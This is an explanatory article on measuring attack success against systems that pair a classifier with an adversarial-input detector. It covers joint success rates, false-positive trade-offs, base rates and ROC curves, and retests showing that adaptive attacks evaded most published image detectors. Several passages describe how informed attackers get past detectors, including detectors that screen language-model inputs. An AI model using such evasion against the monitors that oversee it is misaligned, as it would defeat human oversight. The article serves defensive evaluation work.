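# Attack success and detection rates in systems that combine a detector with a classifier

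## How a detector and a classifier work together, and the rates that describe them

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as a photograph. Since the early 2010s, researchers have known how to make a classifier mislabel a photograph by changing it so slightly that a person hardly notices. One defence is to retrain the classifier on altered pictures, which takes a lot of computing and can make it less accurate on ordinary ones. Another is to leave the classifier as it is and add a detector, which scores each input for signs of an attack and flags the suspicious ones. Some companies that run large language models use the same arrangement, with a detector that checks the text going into or coming out of the model.

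An attacker now has to make the classifier mislabel a picture and also keep the detector from flagging it. *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) says that in a real deployment, an attack counts as a success only if it does both. The paper also observes that earlier work on detection scored the detector separately from whether the attacks worked. Those two scores alone don't determine how often attacks succeed against the combined system.

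### Scores and thresholds

An attacked input is one that an attacker has altered or written, whether or not the attack works. Any other input is clean, or benign. The classifier is fooled when it outputs a wrong label or, under a stricter definition, the specific wrong label the attacker wanted. If the system protects a language model (the guarded model), that model is fooled when it does what the attacker wants, such as answering a request it should refuse.

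Detectors measure very different things, but nearly all of them reduce an input to one number. For example, the network in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (Qin, Frosst and colleagues, 2019) labels an image and then redraws it as if the label were right. The drawing is close to the original if the label is right, but usually further from it if an attack has caused the network to label a 4 as a 9. The detector uses the distance between the image and the drawing as its score, and flags any image whose score exceeds a fixed threshold.

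The usual way to pick that threshold is to run the detector on a batch of clean inputs, the calibration set, and look at their scores. Qin and colleagues set theirs at the 95th percentile of the clean scores, so 5% of the clean images in the batch score above it. The share of clean inputs that the detector flags is the false-positive rate (FPR), which here is 5% on the calibration set by construction. The realised FPR, measured on other clean inputs, can differ. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) aimed for 5% with their own detector and got 5.58% on 5,000 fresh images.

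The designer sets the threshold without using attacked inputs, choosing it to give a particular false-positive rate (FPR), the proportion of clean inputs that the detector flags. The true-positive rate (TPR), the proportion of attacked inputs that the detector flags, then results from that threshold. The threshold, TPR and FPR together make up the detector's operating point.

### Four things that can happen to an attacked input

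Suppose an attacker alters 1,000 images. The classifier mislabels 800 of them. The detector flags 700, and 640 of those 700 are among the 800 that fooled the classifier. Every image falls into one of four cells:

| | Flagged | Unflagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier fooled | 640 | 160 | 800 |
| Classifier not fooled | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

The attack succeeds only on the 160 images that fooled the classifier and went unflagged. The detector flagged the other 640 that fooled the classifier. The detector also missed the 140 unflagged images in the bottom row, but these misses are harmless because the classifier labeled them correctly.

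The rates follow from the table. The classifier attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs that fool the classifier with the detector ignored, is 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. The TPR is 700 out of 1,000, or 70%. The overall attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs that both fool the classifier and go unflagged, is 160 out of 1,000, or 16%. (Some papers report the complement, 84% here, as the system's robust accuracy, and the overall rate itself goes by names such as "joint success rate" and "undetected rate".)

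Qin and colleagues explained that the TPR can't replace the overall rate because failed attacks don't need to be detected. This detector misses 30% of attacks, but that figure alone would make the system seem nearly twice as vulnerable as it is. The share of attacks that fool the classifier, 80%, would be even more misleading on its own.

### Why the two rates don't simply multiply

The overall rate is a joint probability, and the rule for joint probabilities gives

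P(fooled and unflagged) = P(fooled) × P(unflagged, given fooled).

In the example, the first factor is 0.8. Of the 800 images that fooled the classifier, 160 went unflagged, so the second factor is 0.2. Their product is 0.16, as expected.

The second factor must be the detector's miss rate on the images that fooled the classifier. The detector flags 80% of those images (640 of 800), so this miss rate is 20% and the product is 0.8 × 0.2 = 16%. The detector flags only 30% of the attacked images that did not fool the classifier (60 of 200), which brings its TPR over all attacked inputs down to 70% and its overall miss rate up to 30%. Using the overall miss rate would give 0.8 × 0.3 = 24%, which is 1.5 times the true figure. The two calculations agree only if flagging is independent of fooling, meaning that the detector flags the same share of successful attacks as of failed ones.

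Some studies compute TPR over successful attacks only. In the example, this TPR is 80%, and multiplying the classifier's attack success rate by one minus this TPR gives the combined system's exact attack success rate. A "detection rate" with no stated denominator is nearly useless for this calculation, because the same detector on the same thousand images has a rate of 70% or 80% depending on the denominator.

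If only the two separate rates are known, A = P(fooled) and D = P(flagged), both over all attacked inputs, then the overall attack success rate lies between max(0, A − D) and min(A, 1 − D). An image beats the system only if it fools the classifier and is not flagged, so the overall rate is at most A and at most 1 − D. The detector reduces the rate from A by at most D, and the reduction equals D only when every flagged image fooled the classifier.

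With A = 0.8 and D = 0.7, the limits are 10% and 30%. At the low end, all 700 flagged images are among the 800 that fooled the classifier, and 100 get through. At the high end, all 300 unflagged images fooled the classifier. Both cases are consistent with rates of 80% and 70%, so a single figure obtained by multiplication hides a threefold range.

Real systems depart from the independent case in both directions. Yun and colleagues paired their detector with three classifiers already trained on attacked images and measured the outcomes jointly. They report accuracies, which the table below converts to attack success rates by subtraction. The table also adds the bounds.

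| Classifier attack success | TPR | Lower bound | Naive product | Measured overall rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93.2% | 72.1% | 21.0% | 26.0% | 22.6% | 27.9% |
| 87.3% | 63.7% | 23.6% | 31.7% | 25.4% | 36.3% |
| 44.1% | 73.0% | 0% | 11.9% | 16.9% | 27.0% |

The naive product overstates the attacker's success rate for the two weaker classifiers, as in the worked example, but understates it for the strongest, where the attacker succeeds about 17% of the time and the product is 12%. The figures imply that the detector flagged about 62% of the images that fooled this classifier and 82% of those that did not. More than three in five of its alarms were for attacks that had already failed. Underestimating the attacker's success here is worrying because the designer of the system with the strongest classifier is the one who would most like to quote the product.

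Three cases from one detector are weak evidence for a general pattern, but they do show that nobody can assume the sign of the error in advance.

All three measurements came from an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows about the detector and takes it into account. A and D depend on the attack as well as on the classifier and detector, and an adaptive attacker can change both, along with the overlap between them. An overall rate measured against attackers who didn't know about the detector therefore doesn't indicate how the system performs against attackers who do.

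### What the detector does to clean inputs

A clean input also has four possible outcomes, because the classifier may or may not label it correctly and the detector may or may not flag it. The system handles the input properly only when the label is correct and the detector does not flag it. If the system discards flagged inputs, a correct label on one of them does not help the user.

Suppose a classifier alone labels 920 of 1,000 clean images correctly, and a detector flags 50 of the 1,000, an FPR of 5%. If all 50 flagged images were correctly labelled, the system's clean accuracy drops from 92% to 87%. If all 50 were mislabelled, accuracy stays at 92%, and the flags have arguably done some good. If the detector flags 5% of each group, accuracy drops to 87.4%. Again, the two separate rates give only a range for the system's accuracy. Yun and colleagues found that an image classifier's clean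 accuracy fell from 92.49% to 88.70% when they added a detector at an FPR of 5%. The loss was 3.8 points rather than the worst case of 5, presumably because some of the flagged images were hard ones that the classifier had already mislabelled.

How much a false flag matters depends on what the system does next, such as refusing the input or passing it to a person to check. Human review raises a further question about something that neither TPR nor FPR measures.

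### When attacks are rare

Each rate so far is calculated over either attacked inputs or clean inputs alone, so it doesn't depend on how common attacks are. But the person reading the alarms sees a mixture of both and wants to know what share of the alarms come from real attacks.

If the 1,000 attacked images are part of a stream of a million inputs, the other 999,000 are clean. The same detector flags 700 of the attacked images and 5% of the clean ones, which is 49,950. Only about 1.4% of the 50,650 alarms are for attacked images.

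Raising the detection rate barely increases the share of alarms that are real attacks. If the detector caught all 1,000 attacks at the same FPR, that share would still be only about 2%. A much lower FPR would help. For half the alarms to be real at a TPR of 70%, the detector could flag only 700 of the 999,000 clean inputs, an FPR of 0.07%.

The classic treatment of this problem, Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), predates the research on fooling image classifiers. It deals with software that watches a computer network for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is judging a test by its accuracy while ignoring the rarity of what it tests for. In the paper's opening example, a medical test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

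For network intrusion detection, Axelsson imagined a small site that logs a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions. Each intrusion leaves traces in about ten records, so about 20 records in the million are suspicious. If the detector catches 70% of intrusions and raises a false alarm on one innocent event in 100,000, about 58% of its alarms are real. If the false-alarm rate rises to one in 1,000, only about 2% are real, even if the detector catches every intrusion. Axelsson wrote that by that point no one would care when the alarm went off.

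He concluded that the false-alarm rate limits such a system more than its ability to recognise attacks does. He acknowledged that the inputs to his calculation were his own assumptions, and his claim about operators losing faith relied on studies of people supervising industrial plants, because nobody had run the experiment in computer security. Regardless of those assumptions and studies, whenever clean inputs outnumber attacks by a thousand to one, each tenth of a percentage point of FPR produces about as many false alarms as there are attacks.

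The absence of a flag is also hard to interpret. In the million-input stream, 99.97% of the 949,350 unflagged inputs are clean, which is only slightly more than the 99.9% of all inputs that are clean. The other 300 unflagged inputs are attacked, and 160 of those attacks succeed.

If the system refuses flagged inputs automatically, the 1.4% figure matters somewhat less, because no operator is reading the alarms and learning to distrust them. The system still refuses 49,950 clean inputs to stop 640 attacks that would otherwise have worked, and whether that is a good trade depends on how harmful the attacks are.

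### Moving the threshold

Most of these rates depend on the detector's threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the detector flag everything it flagged before, plus any inputs with scores between the new threshold and the old one. The TPR and FPR can therefore only rise or stay the same, while the overall attack success rate and the system's clean accuracy can only fall or stay the same. The classifier attack success rate doesn't change for a given set of attacked inputs, because it is calculated without the detector.

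Yun and colleagues traced this for one simple attack, which fooled an image classifier about 74% of the time without a detector. The last column is again 100 minus their accuracy under attack.

| FPR | TPR | Clean accuracy of the system | Overall attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 57.7% | 91.8% | 28.6% |
| 5% | 86.8% | 88.5% | 8.5% |
| 10% | 95.4% | 84.6% | 2.7% |
| 20% | 99.0% | 76.1% | 0.6% |
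| 30% | 99.6% | 67.2% | 0.2% |

A paper could correctly report that this system lets through 0.2% of attacks or that it keeps almost all of the classifier's clean accuracy, but not both at once. An overall attack success rate means little without the FPR at which it was measured, because a detector can bring the rate to zero by flagging every input.

Qin and colleagues remark that the best row depends on how likely an attack is, and the figures from Yun and colleagues support this. If 1% of inputs are attacked, the system handles 91.6% of all inputs properly at an FPR of 1%, and 84.7% at an FPR of 10%. If half of all inputs are attacked, the higher FPR gives the better result, with 90.9% handled properly at an FPR of 10% and 81.6% at an FPR of 1%.

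When the share of attacks is unknown, Yun and colleagues propose choosing the threshold that maximises clean accuracy times accuracy under attack. The system's accuracy on any mixture of clean and attacked inputs is at least that product, and for this attack the rule gives an FPR of 10%. The smaller of the two accuracies is a tighter lower bound, because the product is that accuracy multiplied by a number below one. Maximising the smaller accuracy gives an FPR of 5%. Both rules treat one refused customer as exactly as bad as one successful attack, which will be wrong in most places that use a detector.

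The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve is the standard way to show all these choices. It plots TPR against FPR as the threshold varies over its whole range. Axelsson explains the curve starting from its endpoints, which are (0, 0) for a detector that flags nothing and (1, 1) for one that flags everything. Flagging inputs at random gives a point on the straight line between them, so a useful detector must stay above that line. Similarly, an operator can reach any point on the line between two points on the curve by choosing at random between their thresholds, with a suitable probability for each. If the curve falls below that line, this random choice performs better than a single threshold between the two.

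Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it (AUROC), which is 0.5 for random flagging and 1 for a perfect detector. AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen attacked input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. It averages the detection rate over every FPR from 0 to 100%, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors without choosing a threshold. However, it describes a deployed system poorly, because such a system runs at a single threshold.

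Two hypothetical detectors with the same AUROC of 0.95 can perform very differently at a low FPR. The TPR of the first rises in a straight line from zero to 100% as the FPR goes from zero to 10%, and stays there. The second catches 90% of attacks with no false positives, and its TPR then rises slowly, reaching 100% only when the FPR does. At an FPR of 1%, the first catches 10% of attacks and the second catches about 90%.

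In practice, usually only a narrow region at the left edge of the ROC curve matters. FPRs from zero to 5% can contribute at most 0.05 to the area under the curve. Axelsson needed a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, and he cut off the horizontal axis of his plots because the region of interest would have been too small to see at full width.

Even the whole ROC curve measures only the detector's performance. Malinin and Gales complained that a standard ROC curve does not count failed attacks in a system's favor. The detector in the worked example would have the same TPR of 70% and FPR of 5% whether all 300 of the attacks it missed fooled the classifier or only 100 did.

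## Ten image detectors retested in 2017: why accuracy alone says little

By 2017, researchers had published detectors for attacked images, and several of them caught nearly every attack their designers tried. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) retested the ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose them, using a stronger attack than many of the designers had used. None of the ten withstood an attacker who knew how it worked.

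The tests used two standard collections of small images, MNIST (70,000 greyscale handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (60,000 colour images of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and airplanes). Without a detector, the classifiers correctly labelled 99.4% of clean MNIST images and 91.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images. The attacker always aimed for one specific wrong label, which is a stricter standard for fooling a classifier than accepting any wrong label.

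Seven of the ten detectors had no public code, so Carlini and Wagner rebuilt them from the published descriptions. Some of their figures therefore come from copies, but for several detectors they first confirmed that the copy did about as well against older, simpler attacks as the original's designers had claimed.

### What the attacker knows

Carlini and Wagner tested under three assumptions about the attacker:

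- With no knowledge, the attacker alters images to fool the classifier and is unaware that a detector exists.
- With full knowledge, the attacker has the detector's design and all of its internal settings.
- With partial knowledge, the attacker knows which detector is in place and how its designers trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data.

A detector that misses attacks from someone unaware of it will also miss attacks from someone better informed, who could send the same images. If a detector withstands a fully informed attacker, it will also withstand one with partial knowledge. The partial-knowledge test is therefore informative only for a detector that stops the unaware attacker but fails against the fully informed one.

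Later papers cited the 2017 study to justify testing only against attackers unaware of the detector, which Carlini and Wagner had not intended. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) called that test a bare minimum in their checklist, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They added that Carlini and Wagner regretted not having made this explicit and discouraged anyone from citing their paper for that purpose.

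### Good on digits, poor on photographs

Two of the ten detectors were neural networks trained on a mixture of clean and attacked images. Grosse and colleagues retrained the classifier with an extra label for attacked images. Gong and colleagues trained a separate network to sort images into clean and attacked. Carlini and Wagner trained both detectors on images from their own stronger attack, which gave them a fair chance of recognising it.

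On MNIST, Gong's and Grosse's detectors both did very well against an attacker unaware of them. Gong's caught 98% of attacked images. Grosse's flagged 98.5% and correctly labelled half of the remaining 1.5%, so the attack success rate was only about 0.75%, half the miss rate.

On CIFAR-10, however, these detectors had to flag 40% of clean images to catch 70% of attacks. Neither group of designers had claimed that its method worked on CIFAR-10. A detector with those rates would still be right 65% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of clean and attacked images, but readers of a paper that reported only this accuracy could not tell that the detector flagged 40% of the clean images.

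### Two detectors with 60% accuracy

A detector's accuracy is the share of all inputs, clean and attacked together, that it sorts correctly. If a share p of the test set is attacked, then

accuracy = p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − FPR).

Carlini and Wagner argued that a detector with 60% accuracy could be either very useful or entirely useless, depending on which errors it makes. Their useful detector has a high TPR at an FPR of 0%, while their useless one catches most attacks but also flags many clean images. On a balanced test set (p = 1/2), accuracy is 60% whenever the TPR exceeds the FPR by 20 percentage points. A detector with 60% accuracy and an FPR of 0% therefore has a TPR of only 20%, which is lower than their wording suggests. A detector with a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 80% has the same accuracy.

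If each of the two detectors screens inputs for a classifier that mislabels every attacked image, the one that flags few inputs lets 80% of attacks through but rejects no clean inputs. The one that flags most inputs stops every attack but also rejects 80% of clean inputs, which makes the system unusable in most applications.

Now suppose that 1,000 inputs in a million are attacked. The cautious detector raises 200 alarms, all of them real. The trigger-happy detector raises 800,200, of which 1,000 are real, or about one attack per 800 alarms. Neither detector has changed, but their accuracies are no longer equal. The cautious detector now scores 99.92%, slightly above the 99.9% that a detector would score if it never flagged anything, and the trigger-happy one scores about 20%.

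A detector can catch every attack and still flag most clean images. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) presents two detectors that flag all attacked MNIST images at every alteration size considered. Their FPR is below 3% for small alterations but reaches about 80% for the largest. Readers can see this problem because the paper reports both rates.

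The cautious detector is more useful than its TPR of 20% suggests, because stacking detectors that never flag clean inputs adds no false alarms. Ten such detectors would catch 89% of attacks if their misses were independent. Li and Li, who designed another of the ten detectors, had built such a stack. Each stage examined a different layer of the classifier, and the system accepted an image only if every stage did. In their own tests, the first stage caught 80% of attacks with no false positives. Against the stronger attack, Carlini and Wagner measured a TPR of 62% and an FPR of 37% for that stage on MNIST. Because each stage added false alarms, the full stack flagged 92% of clean MNIST images and 98% of clean CIFAR-10 images.

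Metzen and colleagues' detector, a network that takes the outputs of the classifier's inner layers as input, caught 99% of simple attacks but only 81% of stronger ones, at a false positive rate of 28%. The table below gives the retest's rates against an attacker unaware of the detector. The last column is calculated with the formula for a balanced test set.

| Detector | Images | TPR | FPR | Accuracy |
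|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse, Gong | CIFAR-10 | 70% | 40% | 65% |
| Metzen | CIFAR-10 | 81% | 28% | 76.5% |
| Li and Li, first stage | MNIST | 62% | 37% | 62.5% |
| Li and Li, first stage | CIFAR-10 | 56% | 40% | 58% |

An accuracy of 76.5% sounds respectable. Yet this detector flags more than a quarter of clean images.

Carlini and Wagner recommended that researchers report both the true positive rate (TPR) and the false positive rate (FPR), and at the very least the TPR at an FPR of 1%, so that readers can compare detectors. They wrote that a full ROC curve would be better still. Their own figures don't meet this standard, since none of the rates in the table is for an FPR of 1%, and the 98.5% for Grosse's detector on MNIST comes with no FPR at all. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) noted that the 2017 study broke the detectors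 without comparing their performance.

A false positive rate (FPR) of 1% is commonly used to compare detectors, but it is not a recommended setting, because false alarms would still far outnumber correct detections wherever attacks are rare.

### One classifier with an extra label

Grosse's design suggests a way to measure the overall attack success rate directly. A classifier with N labels and any detector can be treated together as a single classifier with N + 1 labels. The combined classifier outputs the extra label, "adversarial", whenever the detector flags the input, and the original classifier's label otherwise. Carlini and Wagner used this method on Gong's detector, which was a separate network.

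An attack now succeeds exactly when the combined classifier outputs the wrong label that the attacker chose. The overall attack success rate is therefore an ordinary targeted error rate, which a researcher can find by counting, without multiplying two rates or assuming that they are independent. For a clean image, "adversarial" is a wrong label, so the combined classifier's accuracy on clean images is the clean accuracy of the whole system.

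With full knowledge of the detector, the attack succeeded 100% of the time against both Grosse's and Gong's systems on MNIST. The attacker could change an image as much as necessary, so Carlini and Wagner also measured the size of the changes, as the square root of the summed squared changes to the pixels. The average was 2.05 without a detector, 2.26 with Grosse's and 2.31 with Gong's. The attacker therefore had to change the digits 10% to 13% more to evade the detectors. On CIFAR-10, the increase was less than 5%. With only partial knowledge, the attack on Grosse's system still succeeded 98% of the time, the same as with no detector.

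*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) used the same extra label to check whether published claims about detectors were believable. Tramèr calls a system robust on an image if it labels the clean version correctly and, for every altered version within some distance, either labels it correctly or flags it. Flagging the clean version counts as an error, so a system can't qualify as robust by flagging everything.

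He proved that any system robust in this sense up to a distance ε can be turned into a classifier, with no detector, that is robust up to ε/2. The classifier receives an altered image and searches within ε/2 of it for an image the system doesn't flag. The search always succeeds, because the clean original is within that distance and isn't flagged. Any image it finds is at most ε from the original, so the system must label it correctly. The search would take too much computing to be practical, but a claim of robust detection up to ε still implies that a classifier robust up to ε/2 exists.

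If a paper claims 90% robustness on CIFAR-10 for a system with a detector, when the attacker may shift each pixel by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255, the proof converts this into a classifier with 90% robustness at 4 steps. The best known result at 4 steps without additional data was about 79%. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any in existence. The claims could still be true, but a reader should find them as surprising as a breakthrough in classification, which none of the papers had announced.

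### A detector that nearly held

Carlini and Wagner judged all but one of the ten detectors "completely broken". The exception, designed by Feinman and colleagues, runs the classifier many times with random parts switched off and flags images on which the outputs vary. When the attacker used the stronger attack without any knowledge of the detector, it caught 75% of attacked images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

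The detector still caught 60% of the images from Carlini and Wagner's first attack with full knowledge. Their revised attack succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they could have accurately reported that the detector caught most attacks from a fully informed attacker. Any TPR measured against an adaptive attack therefore depends on how hard the tester tried.

The detector did force attacks to change images more. The average change to an MNIST digit rose from 2.05 to 3.68, which is close to what a person would notice. On CIFAR-10, the average change grew about fivefold but was still invisible.

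### The statistical test of 2019

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, proposed a detector that adds random noise to an image and measures how the classifier's score for each label changes. For an attacked image, the scores tended to shift back towards the true label. On CIFAR-10, the best version flagged 99.1% of attacked images and 0.2% of clean ones. The paper therefore reported both rates, and its FPR was lower than Carlini and Wagner had asked for. In the paper's test with an attacker who knew about the detector, the TPR fell to 71.4%, at an FPR of 4.5%.

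Within the year, Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, retested the method on a different CIFAR-10 classifier. These are their results at one of four noise settings:

| Attack | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the detector | 96.6% | 99.9% |
| Aware, following Roth and colleagues' own test | 3.6% | 48.8% |
| Aware, designed by Hosseini and colleagues | 0.3% | 2.2% |

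In all of these tests, the attacks fooled the classifier more than 99% of the time. The overall attack success rate is therefore close to one minus the TPR, whether or not fooling the classifier and evading the detector are independent. For the attack that Hosseini and colleagues designed, the overall success rate was at least 98.7% at an FPR of 1%. The detector was less likely to flag these attacked images than clean ones.

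The operating point can matter a lot. Raising the FPR from 1% to 5% took Roth and colleagues' own test from catching almost nothing to catching about half of the adversarial inputs. The attack in that comparison was much weaker at the noisiest setting, where the TPR was 77.6% at an FPR of 1%, whereas the attack by Hosseini and colleagues went entirely undetected at that setting.

Hosseini and colleagues then tried to repair the method by training a new detector on images from their own attack. It caught 62.7% of them at an FPR of 5%, but the TPR dropped to 1.7% when the attacker took the new detector into account. After 25 rounds of attacking and retraining, the TPR was 2.9%.

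In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) independently broke the original detector with an attack that always fooled the classifier and never triggered the detector. They examined thirteen recent defences, including this one, and got around all of them. By their account, the share of new defences that designers tested against adaptive attacks had risen from nearly zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Most designers were now running the test that Carlini and Wagner had called for, but with attacks that were too weak.

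### How far researchers have followed the recommendation

Other researchers had distrusted accuracy before Carlini and Wagner. Hendrycks and Gimpel, who designed one of the ten detectors, reported the AUROC instead of accuracy in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (2016) because accuracy depends on the threshold. Xu, Evans and Qi wrote in *Feature Squeezing* (2017) that an accurate detector with a high false positive rate would be useless for many security tasks, since most real inputs are benign. They set their threshold so that at most 5% of clean images exceeded it.

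Even so, later papers still report accuracy. *RAID* (2020) calls it a standard metric, though it also gives the TPR and FPR. *Adversarial Detector with Robust Classifier* (2022) evaluates its detector only by accuracy and AUROC, using 2,000 clean and 2,000 attacked images. On a balanced set like this, an accuracy of 60% can mean two opposite things. *GraphRectify* (2026) relies mainly on AUROC and adds the accuracy at a threshold of 0.5, which doesn't correspond to any fixed FPR. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) lists accuracy first among its metrics but also includes the TPR and a measure of the whole system.

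Other researchers fix the FPR at a different value. *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2022) uses 10%, with the stated hope that the field will raise this standard. *PASA* (2024) sets thresholds for 1%, 5% and 10%, then measures the actual FPR on separate images.

A handful of papers can't establish how common each practice is. Among the recent ones, though, the emphasis on TPR at an FPR of 1% is clearest in those written with a working system in mind. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) emphasises it because false alarms about authentic media cause serious problems for a content moderator. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) does so because a detector that screens everything a software agent reads will see mostly benign text.

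*MechAudit-40* (2026), which concerns attacks on language models, makes the same figure a primary metric and adds two conditions. Researchers must fix the threshold on separate calibration data before they score the final attacks. They may report the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% only if they have enough benign inputs to measure a rate that low, since with 1,000 benign inputs it amounts to a single false alarm.

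## Prior networks and capsule networks: counting only attacks that fool the classifier and go undetected

Carlini and Wagner's extra label made it possible to find the overall attack success rate by counting. Two groups then wrote the same rate as a formula and based their results on it. Malinin and Gales called it the Joint Success Rate in 2018, and Qin and colleagues called it the Undetected Rate in 2019. But the groups chose their thresholds in very different ways, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

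### Uncertainty as a detection score

Malinin and Gales used the classifier's own uncertainty as the detection score. An ordinary classifier outputs one probability per label. If it gives 50% to "cat" and 50% to "dog", the picture may be familiar but ambiguous, or it may be unlike anything in the training data. A prior network separates these cases by outputting a distribution over possible sets of label probabilities. This distribution should be narrow for familiar pictures, including ambiguous ones, and wide for unfamiliar ones.

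The score is a quantity called mutual information:

score = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions.

Entropy measures how undecided a prediction is, and an even choice between two labels has an entropy of one bit. If the distribution puts all its weight on a 50/50 prediction, both terms of the score are one bit, so their difference is zero. If it instead puts half its weight on "certainly a cat" and half on "certainly a dog", the average prediction is still 50/50, with an entropy of one bit, but each separate prediction has an entropy of zero, so the score is one bit.

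Malinin and Gales expected attacked images to score high because the alterations make them unlike natural photographs. They trained one prior network to treat CIFAR-10 images as familiar and images from CIFAR-100, which has 100 different labels, as strange. For another, they added images altered by a simple attack to the strange ones. They compared these networks with an ordinary classifier, using the entropy of its prediction as the score, and with a version of the same classifier that ran many times with random parts switched off, as in Feinman's detector.

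### The Joint Success Rate

In their formula, an attack is a process that returns either an altered image that fools the classifier or nothing at all. For a threshold T, each attempt gets a value of 1 or 0 from an indicator function:

- I = 1 if the attempt returned an image and that image scores below T.
- I = 0 if the image scores T or above, or if the attempt returned nothing.

The Joint Success Rate is the average of I over all N attempts. A failed attempt adds nothing to the sum but still counts in N, so it lowers the rate. In the earlier worked example with 1,000 altered images, the rate is 16%.

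Malinin and Gales defined fooling the classifier from the attacker's point of view, so a targeted attack succeeds only if it produces the label the attacker chose. They pointed out that the system's designer doesn't know which label that is and might count any wrong label as a successful attack. For the same images and threshold, the designer's success rate for attacks can't be lower than the attacker's.

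### When "positive" means accepted

Malinin and Gales call an input positive when the detector accepts it as natural, whereas most papers on detectors call an input positive when the detector flags it. Their false-positive rate is therefore the share of attacks that the detector lets through, rather than the share of natural inputs that it flags.

| Term in Malinin and Gales | What it measures | Usual equivalent |
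|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | Clean inputs accepted | 1 − FPR |
| False-negative rate | Clean inputs rejected | FPR |
| False-positive rate | Attacked inputs accepted | 1 − TPR |
| Joint Success Rate | Attacked inputs that fool the classifier and are accepted | Overall attack success rate |

The detector in the worked example has a true-positive rate (TPR) of 70% and a false-positive rate (FPR) of 5%. With the labels reversed, its TPR is 95% and its FPR is 30%. The ordinary AUROC is the same either way, because renaming the two groups doesn't change how their scores compare.

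*Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training* (Yin, Rohde and Kolouri, 2019) also uses the reversed labels, with natural images as the positives. Its system has one detector per label. The classifier assigns a label, and the detector for that label tests whether the image is a natural example of it. The paper's "false-positive rate" is the share of all attacked images that the classifier mislabels and the detector accepts, so it is again the overall attack success rate.

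Yin and colleagues compared detectors at an operating point with "1.0 FPR" on attacked images and "0.95 TPR" on natural ones. Here, an FPR of 1.0 means that every attack beats the system, not that the detector flags every clean image, as it usually would. The TPR of 0.95 means that the detector accepts 95% of clean images. The researchers then measured how much an attacker has to change an image to reach this operating point. The average change on MNIST was 5.65 for their best system, compared with the 3.68 that Carlini and Wagner had measured for Feinman's detector.

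Yin and colleagues use the same fraction again as the "error" of a classifier that can reject inputs. They note that this error no longer equals one minus the accuracy, because rejecting an attacked image is proper handling even though the image gets no correct label.

### One number for both kinds of error

The Joint Success Rate depends on the threshold, so Malinin and Gales had to choose one at which to quote it. They used the equal-error point, where the share of attacks that succeed equals the share of clean inputs that the detector rejects. In the usual terms, this is the threshold at which

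overall attack success rate = FPR.

As the detector gets stricter, the share of attacks that succeed falls and the share of clean inputs rejected rises, so the two meet at one value, the Joint Success Rate. A rate of 15% means that 15% of attacks succeed and the system rejects 15% of clean inputs. A designer can't improve this figure by flagging every input, which is an advantage over quoting the overall rate alone.

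However, finding the equal-error point requires the results of the attack, and a stronger attack changes both the threshold and the FPR. The prior network trained on attacked images had a Joint Success Rate of roughly zero against a simple attack and up to 15% against stronger ones, but these figures come from different thresholds on the same detector, one that rejects almost no clean images and one that rejects 15% of them. A designer who has to fix the threshold before any attack can't use both.

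Some of the equal-error points are also useless in practice. Where the Joint Success Rate exceeds 90%, as it did for the ordinary classifier, the threshold rejects more than 90% of clean images.

The equal-error figure still limits the overall rate at other thresholds. Lowering the FPR can't lower the overall rate, so at any FPR below the equal-error value, at least that share of attacks succeeds. For example, a Joint Success Rate of 15% implies an overall rate of at least 15% at an FPR of 5%. Conversely, the equal-error value lies between the FPR and the overall rate at any threshold, so in the worked example it is between 5% and 16%.

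### How the prior networks did

In tests where the attacker was unaware of the detector, the ordinary classifier and the version with parts randomly switched off performed almost identically. Both could detect the simple attack, but two stronger attacks achieved Joint Success Rates above 90% even with small changes to the image. The plain prior network did somewhat better: the rate peaked at 80%, and reaching that peak required larger changes. For the prior network trained on attacked images, the rate peaked at 15%, and only within a narrow range of change sizes.

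Rates of 80% and 90% mean that the detector is working backwards, giving attacked images lower uncertainty scores than clean ones. Malinin and Gales note that a Joint Success Rate above 50% implies an AUROC below 0.5, and that reversing the detector would then improve it. Strictly, the implication is guaranteed only above about 71%, which both rates exceed, because the AUROC can be as high as one minus the square of the equal-error value. Reversing the detector would help only against attacks of that type. Malinin and Gales also suggest flagging any score that is too far from a normal value in either direction, but this adds a second setting and makes the trade-offs harder to analyse.

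All four systems did well against attacks crafted on a separately trained copy of the network. The plain prior network did worst of the four, although it beat both comparison systems when the attacker had access to the network itself.

Malinin and Gales also tested an attacker who took the detector into account. The attack produced the chosen label almost every time against the ordinary classifier, 45% of the time against the plain prior network, and 40% of the time against the prior network trained on attacked images. These are classifier attack success rates, so the overall rates can be no higher. The AUROC for the prior networks fell by about 10 percentage points.

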